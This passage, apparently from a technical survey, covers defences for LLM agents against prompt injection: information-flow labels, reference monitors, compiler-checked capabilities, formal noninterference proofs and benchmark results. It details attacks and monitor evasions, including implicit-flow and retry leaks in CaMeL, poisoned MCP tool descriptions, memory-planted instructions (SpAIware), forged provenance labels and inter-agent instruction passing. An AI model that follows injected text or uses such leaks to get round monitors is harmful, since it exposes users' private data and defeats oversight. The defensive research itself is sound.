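Strict labels block some legitimate requests, so a practical system needs a controlled way to relax them. Endorsement is an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, as when the user confirms that the address in the notes is Ruth's. Its counterpart for secrecy is declassification, an explicit decision to let restricted data reach people its label would otherwise exclude. For example, the user might declassify the full budget so that an outside accountant can see it.

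Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives its planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. When the planner needs to inspect a variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents first. Their example is an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. Reading the list would normally make the context untrusted, so the user would have to approve all ten calls separately. Endorsement lets the user approve the list once, after which the agent can make the calls without further approval.

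Endorsing the whole email once saves effort, but it covers everything in the email. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, a user who approves each call can reject that one. A user who endorses the email has to spot the item in the text, and if they miss it, trusted action will no longer stop the call. Endorsement works best for short pieces of data that the user can judge, such as one address.

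Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket declassification. They argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve the specific call. A user may be willing to let the agent send the budget to the accountant today, but not to anyone else.

Software can also endorse data without asking anyone. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but they warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantees. If the detector misses an attack, the monitor will treat the attacker's text as trusted. A false address would be especially likely to get through, since it contains no instruction to detect.

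### Why the monitor is ordinary code

Bhattarai and Vu use a deterministic program to decide whether to allow a tool call, because an attacker might be able to manipulate a language model into making the wrong decision. The program relies on facts such as the user's identity, the data's labels and the tool's permissions.

These requirements date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that existing systems were designed to contain accidents and couldn't withstand a malicious user. Such a user could write a program that took control of the operating system, which was supposed to enforce the rules. Every known "tiger team", a group that tested a system by trying to break in, had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would prove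 little, because the team might have missed flaws. The report concluded that designers had to build security in from the start.

The design associated with this work is the reference monitor, a component that must check every attempt to use a protected resource, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. An agent's monitor works the same way, with the model in place of the untrusted user. Bhattarai and Vu want the trusted part to be a few components that work without a language model: the code that reads proposed calls, applies the policies, tracks the labels, operates the tools and keeps a log.

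If an agent has an email tool and a shell, a monitor that checks only the email tool offers little protection, because the agent could send a file with a shell command instead. Checking the name of every tool isn't enough either. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool might start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The monitor would then apply a rule that fit only the tool's old behavior.

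Restrictions can also get lost between programs. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system gives the mail service a credential that permits sending mail in general. The service can verify that the credential is genuine and still send a different message to a different recipient. To prevent this, the mail service has to receive the full restriction, or the monitor has to enforce it before the request reaches the service.

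Some limits require the monitor to keep records. Suppose the user allows the agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Neither breaks its own limit, but together they can buy two. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it, so that the other agent cannot buy a second item.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

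A monitor decides on each call while the agent is working, so it may deny the third call in a task after the first two have gone through. A compiler can catch some violations before the program runs. The 1977 paper *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a method, simple enough to include in most compilers, for proving that a program's supposedly non-confidential results can't depend on confidential input.

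*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler in this way to check an agent's permissions. Its system, TACIT, was released in March 2026 and has the agent write short programs in the language Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. A program can affect the outside world only through capabilities, which are values that grant access to something such as a file or network connection. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use and rejects code that uses one it isn't allowed to.

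TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can process the contents only with pure functions, which compute a result and do nothing else. If the full budget were classified, the compiler would treat these two operations differently:

```scala
val budget = readClassified("budget.txt")
budget.map(text => text.toUpperCase)            // accepted
budget.map(text => mail.send(outsider, text))   // rejected
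```

Converting the text to capitals has no outside effect, and the result stays in the wrapper. Sending it requires the mail capability, so the compiler rejects that operation. A program's access to a folder also lasts only for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to use it afterwards. TACIT bans the features of Scala that would let code get around these checks.

The model that writes the programs never receives the classified text. If the agent prints a classified summary, the user sees the summary, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. A separate trusted model without tools can read classified text and summarise it, and its answer stays classified.

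Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, TACIT lets the model that writes the code see ordinary tool results. A poisoned web page can therefore influence what the model writes, but the compiler still rejects any program that exceeds the capabilities it was given. Odersky and colleagues assume that the model might be hostile, so the protection of secrets doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack.

They tested this with two models on a software project that contained passwords, a database and confidential documents. Each model went through 120 trials with injected instructions and 11 in which the user's own request was malicious. With the wrapper, neither model's output revealed a secret. Without it, secrets appeared in 2 of 131 trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 of 131 for MiniMax M2.5, mostly when the user had asked for them.

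Odersky and colleagues also ran two other models on AgentDojo, with 963 attacks on each, and only one attack counted as a success. In that case, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews containing the attacker's recommendation of another hotel. They attribute this success to the benchmark's scoring, since their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. But the attacker's text still reached the user, just as the false approval reaches Ruth.

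The compiler can't always check limits on folders in advance, because a file's location may not be determined until the program runs, so TACIT enforces those limits at that point. TACIT also can't control what an outside program does once the agent has started it, so Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access.

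The wrapper protects secrets, but it doesn't track whether ordinary values are trustworthy. If the summary isn't classified and the agent is allowed to email anyone, a program that sends the summary to the contractor's address will compile, because a false address is still valid text. To stop that email, the designer would have to restrict the mail capability to approved recipients or check where the address came from.

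## What has been proved about separated agents, and where they still leak

Labels protect an agent only if the software updates them correctly at every step of every program a planner might write. Tests cannot cover all of those programs, so researchers have begun to prove properties of whole agents. In doing so, they have found leaks in designs that looked sound, including CaMeL.

### Noninterference, and why useful agents violate it

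Most of this work starts from a property called noninterference. Suppose a system has secret inputs $s$ and public inputs $x$, and an observer sees some of its outputs. The system has the property if changing the secrets never changes what the observer sees:

$$\mathrm{Obs}(s,x)=\mathrm{Obs}(s',x)\quad\text{for all } s,\ s' \text{ and } x.$$

The same definition applies to trust if untrusted text replaces the secrets and the agent's trusted actions replace what the observer sees. An agent that meets this definition would take the same trusted actions whatever the contractor wrote in the budget notes.

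Useful agents usually violate both versions by design. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. Anyone who sends a request learns something private, as the user intended. An agent that pays invoices violates the trust version, because the payee comes from an untrusted document.

### A language in which every value carries a label

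One response is to keep noninterference and make every exception to it explicit. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) take this approach in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, which presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Once a program sends the notes to the model, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so do the model's replies.

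If the reply is code, the code runs under the conversation's label, and every value it computes inherits that label. An agent can therefore read poisoned text and then write and run a program, but a payment tool that requires trusted arguments will reject any value from that program. A program can also open a temporary conversation, clear it, ask one question and then discard the conversation. This isolates the question as a quarantined model would, without building two models into the agent.

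The main theorem is that every LLMbda program, including any that the model writes while the agent is running, has a form of noninterference. The theorem holds whatever the model writes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually runs the agents and calls the model.

The theorem has to allow for two complications. Models reply at random, and a policy check can stop a program partway through. It therefore compares the probabilities of what the observer sees, and permits differences that unfinished runs could account for. Suppose an agent behaves as follows with two different secrets:

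| What the observer sees | Probability with secret A | Probability with secret B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "No" | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No result, because the program didn't finish | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The test adds up the larger probability for each visible result, which here gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The agent passes because the total is no more than 1, so the two columns could become identical if more of the runs finished. An agent that said "yes" 90% of the time with one secret and "no" 90% of the time with the other would have a total of 1.8 and fail. Garby and colleagues also prove that, for an agent that passes, the distance between the visible results is at most the average probability of not finishing, so a passing agent that always finishes reveals nothing about the secret.

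LLMbda programs can endorse untrusted data explicitly. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never releases a secret, because the language tracks trust and secrecy separately. Endorsement also has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted label, so an attacker can't get the agent to write a program that endorses the attacker's data. That protection fails if an earlier step has endorsed the attacker's text.

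### Leaks in CaMeL's labels

CaMeL has no comparable theorem. One difficulty is that labels have to follow a program's conditions as well as its data. Suppose a program sends an outsider a 1 if the user's notes contain a certain fact and a 0 if they don't. Neither number is secret, but the choice between them reveals the fact. Dongol proved that a simplified model of CaMeL's normal mode leaks in this way. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which is meant to prevent such leaks by labelling values according to the conditions that control them.

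Following conditions is harder than it sounds, because a program can reveal a secret through a step it doesn't take. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses a leak that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. This program shows how it works:

```python
low = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="rich!")
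```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it under a secret condition, but only if the program actually makes the change.

| | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| `low` after the first test | False, secret | True, public |
| `rich` after the second test | True, public | False, public |
| Email | Sent | Not sent |

When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would have changed `rich`. The variable keeps its public label although its value now reveals the balance, and the monitor allows the email. LLMbda's interpreter prevents the equivalent leak by stopping any program that tries to add to a public conversation because of a secret condition. Stopping the program can still reveal one yes-or-no fact, which the theorem permits.

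The second fault lets CaMeL release such facts repeatedly. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planner for another attempt. This retry loop is ordinary Python that runs outside the label-tracking interpreter. Whether the monitor blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, but the next attempt starts without a label recording this. A series of attempts can therefore extract the whole secret one bit at a time, and fourteen bits are enough to identify any four-digit PIN. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, but with no formal guarantee.

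Garby and colleagues also mention a simpler bug, in which CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into quoted text. This bug may matter more in practice, because email-writing programs constantly insert values this way.

The contractor can't easily exploit the first fault, because the planner that writes the program never reads the notes. But the labels are meant to catch mistakes in the planner's programs, and these faults let some mistakes through.

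### An agent built in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda. To avoid CaMeL's problem with retries, Randori first lets the model test its program on an artificial bank account and files. The model can correct the program as often as needed, since the errors reveal no real data. Only the finished program runs on the user's data.

Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in a test on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, with each case run three times on each of three models. Both failures came from the same case, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the planner had endorsed the contents because the task required it. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the attack, but it also could not have made a legitimate payment from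 the file.

The score is weaker evidence for the labels than it looks. In 97 of the 144 cases, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, so fixing the plan in advance is enough to stop it. With its policy checks off, CaMeL still resisted all but 5 of the 622 attacks that could be scored. The theorem is better evidence because it also covers attacks the benchmark leaves out.

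In two of CaMeL's five failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner therefore wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which caused the failures by letting whoever wrote the file choose the tools.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol replaces noninterference with a property called relative security, which compares the real agent with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the reference agent.

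More precisely, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two possible values of the user's secret data, and let $a$ be the text the attacker supplies. Whenever the real agent's visible behaviour differs between the two secrets,

$$\mathrm{Real}(s_1,a)\neq\mathrm{Real}(s_2,a),$$

there must be some text $a'$ for which the reference agent's behaviour differs as well:

$$\mathrm{Ref}(s_1,a')\neq\mathrm{Ref}(s_2,a').$$

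If an injection makes the meeting assistant send the user's calendar, the agent still satisfies relative security, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine meeting request. It violates relative security if the injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no meeting request would have produced the code. The plan defines what the agent may disclose, so nobody has to write a separate policy for each task.

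This definition can be too weak. Suppose a plan lets a stranger submit one guess at a password and learn whether it is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole password. The agent still meets the definition because, for any two passwords, some guess would have told them apart, even though the attacker learned far more than one guess could reveal. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which this agent fails, in which $a'$ may depend only on what the attacker sent, not on the secrets.

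### The fence theorem

Dongol uses "fence" to mean a monitor that takes tools away from the agent. The main result is that if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently revokes every tool an injection could call, then the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan. The agent also meets the stricter definition.

1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to obey.
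2. After that read, the monitor silently refuses every injected call.
3. The monitor treats the plan's own calls in the same way for both agents.
4. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from the real agent as from the reference agent.

When the tool is revoked matters because the model can obey an instruction at any point after reading it. Suppose an agent reads an email, looks up an account number and only then loses its email tool. The model could send the account number before the tool is revoked. Revoking the tool between the email and the lookup protects the account number, but the model could still send private data already in the agent's memory. Preventing both leaks requires revoking the tool by the time the email arrives.

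The budget agent would have to lose its email tool when it opened the notes, so it couldn't send Ruth the summary. Under relative security, this isn't a failure, because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that refuses every call passes automatically.

User approval lets an agent keep using a tool after it has read untrusted text, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. If the monitor treats approval of a reply as permission for the agent's next email, an injected call can use that permission to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. If the approval covers the exact text of the reply, an injected email gets through only if its text matches. Dongol proves that exact-text approval prevents leaks through the content or order of messages, provided the model eventually stops obeying injections. Timing can still leak information, because an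 injected email that matches the approved reply goes out slightly early. An attacker who notices learns that the private data was the same as the reply.

Dongol proved or disproved relative security for 25 small example agents and checked the results in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. They support six rules for designing monitors:

| Rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Revoke tools no later than the first untrusted read | An injected call sends private data before the monitor acts |
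| Control reads as well as calls | An injected program opens one of two pages on the attacker's site, depending on a secret |
| Approve exact calls | An injected call uses the user's approval to send something else |
| Use up any limited allowance of calls before reading untrusted text | An injected call uses the allowance first |
| Restore tools only in a fresh session | The model obeys an old email once it can send messages again |
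| Keep refusals from revealing what the agent tried to send | An error message gives the attacker the data that the monitor blocked |

In another example, a monitor lets the agent open only one web address, that of a harmless newsletter. An attacker injects an instruction to open the newsletter if a secret number is 0 and the attacker's site otherwise. The monitor blocks the attacker's site, but the attacker only needs to see whether the agent opened the newsletter to learn whether the number is 0.

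### What the proofs leave out

Relative security covers only leaks. An agent could still count as secure if an injection made it delete files or redirect a payment, as long as this revealed nothing to the attacker. The theorem assumes that the planner works correctly. It doesn't apply to agents that choose each call as they go, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

The basic fence theorem covers injections that make one tool call at a time. Longer injected programs can overwrite a value that the plan later sends. Dongol proves a version for such programs, but it requires the software to discard any changes they make to the plan's data and the monitor to block their reads as well as their calls. In both versions, the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, but a real model might decide when to obey after seeing a secret or a refusal from the monitor.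 The proofs also exclude tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, which would receive the agent's queries.

LLMbda's theorem covers agents that write new code as they go, but it treats tools as part of the program, while real tools run on other people's computers. The developer also has to label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a planner from endorsing data too freely.

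Parts that are secure separately can also be insecure when combined. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that can only read email is secure, and so is one that can only open web pages, but an agent that can do both leaks.

### When protected agents pass text to each other

Many systems now divide work among several agents, one of which receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be unsafe even if every agent runs CaMeL. They built one with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to also send the applicants' details to an outside address.

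1. The database agent fetched the records without showing them to its planner.
2. The coordinating agent had a quarantined model summarise the records, again without showing its planner the text.
3. The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into a request to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Its planner read the attacker's text and wrote a program with an extra email in it.

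Each agent followed a plan based on what it had received as trusted input. The failure happened when text that one agent had handled as untrusted became another agent's instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will cause one agent to pass that data to another as an instruction. The proof assumes that agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool, as most useful agents can. It doesn't establish how often users make such requests.

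Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for talking to each other. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads. The other carries data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't see. In the budget example, the first call below is unsafe and the second is safe:

```python
mail_agent(f"Send this summary to Ruth: {summary}")

mail_agent(
    message="Send the attached summary to Ruth.",
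    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and labels travel with the data to the next agent. To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | No protection | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
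| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack on the individually protected agents that succeeded did so because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. The average of 0.2% probably understates the danger, because AgentDojo's attacks were written for single agents. An attacker who knew how the agents worked together could target the point where one passes text to another.

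Multi-CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity across the whole system. The tests used no policies on the values in tool calls, so attacks that supply false addresses or steer branches could still work. The proof covers only systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages freely would need further rules. The current software also inherits CaMeL's fault with skipped branches, so it could treat an instruction that depends on a tool result as trusted. It avoids CaMeL's other fault because it doesn't retry failed programs.

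### What has to be trusted

Besides a sound interpreter and monitor, all these guarantees depend on parts of the system that attackers may be able to reach.

**Tool descriptions have to be honest**, because the planner trusts them when it writes a plan. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets outside companies supply tools and their descriptions. A malicious supplier can hide an instruction in a description, such as to pass the user's login key to the tool. The supplier can also instruct the agent to misuse someone else's tool, for example by sending the user's mail to the attacker through a legitimate mail service.

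Dongol shows that revoking only the malicious supplier's tools doesn't stop this second attack. The monitor has to treat the descriptions as untrusted text and revoke every tool an injection could use. In Dongol's example, that leaves only a tool that emails the user's chosen recipient. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal for suppliers to sign each version of a tool's definition. A signature would reveal whether someone else had altered the definition, but a dishonest supplier can sign a dishonest description.

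**Memory must keep the labels that mark data as untrusted.** In a 2024 attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, a page the user asked about could make the assistant save an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded that instruction, which made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages. Loading the image sent the messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model of the attack, the agent leaks if the monitor treats memory as part of a clean start, but is secure if the monitor treats loading memory as an untrusted read.

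**Provenance has to survive every hand-over.** Multi-CaMeL passes labels between agents that all run its software, but agents in different organisations may not trust each other's records. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing the labels, in a system designed for attacks hidden in images, such as a company logo in an email signature. When a tool extracts the hidden text, the software that connects agents to tools labels that text untrusted and signs the label with an HMAC, a code computed from the record and a secret key. Altering the label without the key makes the code invalid.

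A signature can't show that an agent has presented the right label. A compromised agent could act on the hidden instruction but present a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated file. The connecting software therefore also keeps its own ledger of what has entered each agent's context, and it blocks sensitive calls from any context that contains untrusted text. Yocam and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributed:

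| Version | Genuine label from an unrelated file | Forged label sent to another system |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and ledger | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ledger only | Blocked | Leaked |
| Signature only | Leaked | Blocked |

In the main test, the full system blocked all 24 attacks, while a keyword filter missed 15. Unsigned labels also blocked all 24, because that test had no compromised agent passing labels between systems.

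The design marks a result as untrusted only if a registered decoding tool produced it or if it depends on such a result, so ordinary email text would need other labels. An agent can also restate the hidden instruction in its own words over a channel that the software doesn't monitor. Signing the labels with an HMAC is awkward for separate organisations, because checking an HMAC takes the same key as making one, so another company that could verify the labels could also forge them. A public-key signature would avoid this.

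**Policies have to be correct.** The proofs show that an agent obeys its rules, but a bad rule can still permit harm. Under relative security the plan serves as the policy, so a plan that sends the user's calendar to everyone who writes to them counts as secure. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey extract rules from policy documents or generate code to enforce them. If the translation loses a restriction, the monitor will allow actions that the original policy prohibited, even if its code has no bugs.

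## What separation costs, and which tasks it rules out

Suppose a colleague emails the user a to-do list: book a meeting room, send the auditors a copy of the budget and move Friday's review to Monday. The user tells the agent, "Carry out the to-do list in this email." A planner that never reads the email can't write a program for this task, because the right tool calls depend on what the colleague wrote. If the agent reads the email and acts on it, anyone who can add a line to the email can make the agent call a tool.

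### How much the text decides

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the right tool calls depend on the data. The table below divides them more finely, to show where a fixed plan starts to fail.

| What the untrusted text decides | Example | What a fixed plan can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Forward the notes to Ruth | The whole task |
| A value | Email Ruth at the address in the notes | The whole task, unless the monitor rejects the address |
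| Which planned branch to take | Send the budget if finance has approved it | The whole task, though a false statement can pick the branch |
| How many times to act | Pay every invoice in a folder | A loop, perhaps with a limit on the number of payments |
| Which actions to take | Carry out the to-do list | Only the actions on a menu written in advance |

Costa and colleagues suggest the menu in the last row. The planner lists a few permitted actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, and the quarantined model picks one after reading the text. The agent can then complete a to-do list if every item is on the menu, but it can also carry out an item an attacker added if that item is on the menu. A longer menu allows more legitimate tasks but also more attacks.

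In AgentDojo, data-dependent tasks are about as common in messaging (9 of 21) as in banking, but rare in travel (2 of 20) and office work. Researchers wrote these tasks for a benchmark, so the shares are weak evidence of what people ask real agents to do.

### The objection from useful work

People use agents largely because they don't know what their data contains. A user who already knew what was on the list could give the orders directly. For a user who doesn't know, acting on someone else's text is the whole job, and a defence that forbids it also prevents the agent from doing that job. The pairwise theorem shows that if an honest list and a poisoned one look identical, an agent that never obeys the poisoned list never obeys the honest one either. A model trained to resist injection would at least carry out most honest lists.

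One option is to endorse the list, which means marking it as trusted. Three of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, which Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, can't do without endorsement. When they removed endorsement, the number of successful runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. But Randori's planner endorses the file before reading it, so the decision depends on the wording of the user's request, not the file's contents. Endorsement means more if the user reads the list first, but that takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

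The agent can also check the text against a source the attacker can't edit. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an employee handling an invoice compares it with the purchase order and the vendor's record before deciding whether to continue. An agent could make the same comparison, and it could look for each item on the to-do list in a task tracker that only the user's team can edit. This check works only for claims that someone has recorded elsewhere.

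The last option is to let the agent read the text but give up some of its powers. Kolluri and colleagues describe a run where a user asked Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, to summarise the day's appointments and find a password reset link in a recent email. Prudentia worked out that it wouldn't need any protected tools after reading the text, so it finished the task without interrupting the user to ask for endorsement. An order hidden in an appointment couldn't have triggered a payment. But a fake reset link could still have reached the user, and the mailbox contained a second message about passwords from an AOL address. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES failed to return the right link in a similar task because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones.

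These replies don't solve one kind of task, in which the text names a consequential action, no record confirms it, and the user doesn't want to read the text. A separated agent must then refuse or ask the user, while an ordinary agent goes ahead and relies on its model to guess correctly. That risk may be sensible for booking a meeting room, but not for sending out the budget.

### How many tasks agents stop completing

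According to Kolluri and colleagues, deterministic defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The original FIDES tests, which ran GPT-4o without attacks, show where such losses come from.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | FIDES, policy checks off | FIDES, policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
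| Messaging | 93.3% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Over all 97 tasks, these rates work out to about 82% for the ordinary agent, 61% for FIDES without policy checks and 52% with them. Most of the loss therefore appeared even without policy checks. GPT-4o handled hidden data poorly, confusing variable names and making unnecessary calls. In one messaging task, it looked up the list of channels although the user had already named the right one, and the result made its context untrusted.

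Better models have reduced this part of the loss. In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES without policy checks trailed the ordinary agent by an average of 23.7 percentage points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 with o1, a reasoning model. In later tests by Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES with GPT-5 completed more tasks than the ordinary agent when a person could approve any blocked call.

A better model can't recover the points lost to the policy checks themselves. The checks lowered FIDES's score by 16.2 points in messaging and 12.5 in banking, where many tasks are data dependent, but by only 4.5 in office work. Many of the banking failures were intended. When a task tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file, FIDES reads the file and the monitor then refuses the payment.

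Hiding data still helps an agent complete tasks once the checks are on. When Costa and colleagues applied the same checks to an ordinary agent that read every result, it completed only 20% of the messaging tasks, less than half the share that FIDES completed.

CaMeL's losses in banking are larger. Garby and colleagues ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With policy checks off, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs using the model GPT-5.2 and 34 using the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it succeeded in 18 with each model. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a drop of nearly half with both models is unlikely to be chance. TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through the programming language Haskell, showed the same pattern in messaging, where it fell from 15 of 21 tasks to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

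Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and its checks always on. Garby and colleagues present this as near-perfect security with no real loss of usefulness, but Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Endorsement doesn't fully explain Randori's lead over CaMeL, because Randori without it still succeeded in 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18. Policy strictness therefore probably matters a great deal, and a single figure for the usefulness lost to separation can be misleading.

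### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair because researchers test the protected agent without human help against an ordinary agent that may take any action. In practice, many ordinary agents stop to ask for approval. For example, GitHub's Copilot Chat can read files on its own in Microsoft's code editor but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. A protected agent has to ask only when a call breaks a policy, so it could save its user work even if it completes fewer tasks alone.

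They propose two measures. Let $v_i$ be the number of times the agent needs a person to approve a call or endorse data during task $i$. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the total over the tasks the agent completes:

$$\text{HITL load}=\sum_{i\ \text{completed}} v_i.$$

The task completion rate at $k$, written TCR@$k$, is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with no more than $k$ interruptions each:

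$$\mathrm{TCR@}k=\frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v_i\le k}{n}.$$

TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone, and TCR@∞ measures what it can do with unlimited approvals. According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier studies compared the protected agent's TCR@0 with the ordinary agent's TCR@∞.

Their ten-item to-do list shows how the measures work. Without endorsement, the task adds 10 to the load and counts as completed only when $k$ is at least 10. With endorsement, it adds 1 and counts as completed when $k$ is at least 1. The agent can't complete the task at $k=0$ in either case.

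Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo. The first asks for approval before every consequential call. The second adds labels and policy checks to the first, but doesn't hide any data. The third is FIDES, and the fourth is Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning. The table shows their scores without attacks.

| Agent | TCR@0, GPT-4o | TCR@0, GPT-5 | TCR@∞, GPT-5 | HITL load, GPT-5 |
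|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks every time | 28.0% | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary with labels | 38.4% | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.3% | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 42.5% | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia working alone completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. When Prudentia could ask for help, it asked about once for every ten tasks it completed. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed more tasks alone than Prudentia did, so planning around the policies seems to need a strong model. The load leaves out unfinished tasks, so an agent can have a low load and still fail many tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of just 7.8, but it completed only 56.3% of the tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent.

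Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, depending on the environment, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, which are small if they save the user even one interruption.

On WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks in copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack and never needed a person to step in. But WASP users only ever ask the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which doesn't depend on what the page contains, so the result doesn't show how Prudentia would handle to-do lists. The AgentDojo tests do include tasks that depend on data, but they used the same loose policies as the original FIDES tests, which ignored the labels on arguments. Rules strict enough to stop a false address for Ruth would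 block more calls and require a person to step in more often.

Results from Anthropic cast doubt on another of the comparison's assumptions, that a person would spot and stop any harmful call. In a test that Willison quotes, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent, and partway through the session one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. This strengthens the case for asking less often, since people who face constant requests may stop reading them. It also weakens the claim that approvals make any of the four agents safe, and the same inattention could affect endorsements.

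Products are also moving away from agents that always ask for approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, software decides which actions may go ahead, and Anthropic estimated that it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in that test. Compared with an agent like this, a separated agent saves the user few approvals. It offers a guarantee instead of a high detection rate, but there are still tasks it can't complete.

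### Removing a capability instead

Developers can avoid much of this engineering by giving the agent less access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them stops the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

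- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with human approval. The change to the third property matters because an agent can do serious harm without sending anything out, such as by deleting files. The budget agent has all three, and its designer could remove any one of them.

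| Property removed | What the budget agent would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read only documents that outsiders can't edit | The agent can't use the shared notes, and an attacker might take over a colleague's account |
| Private data | Open the notes but no other files | The summary goes to the contractor |
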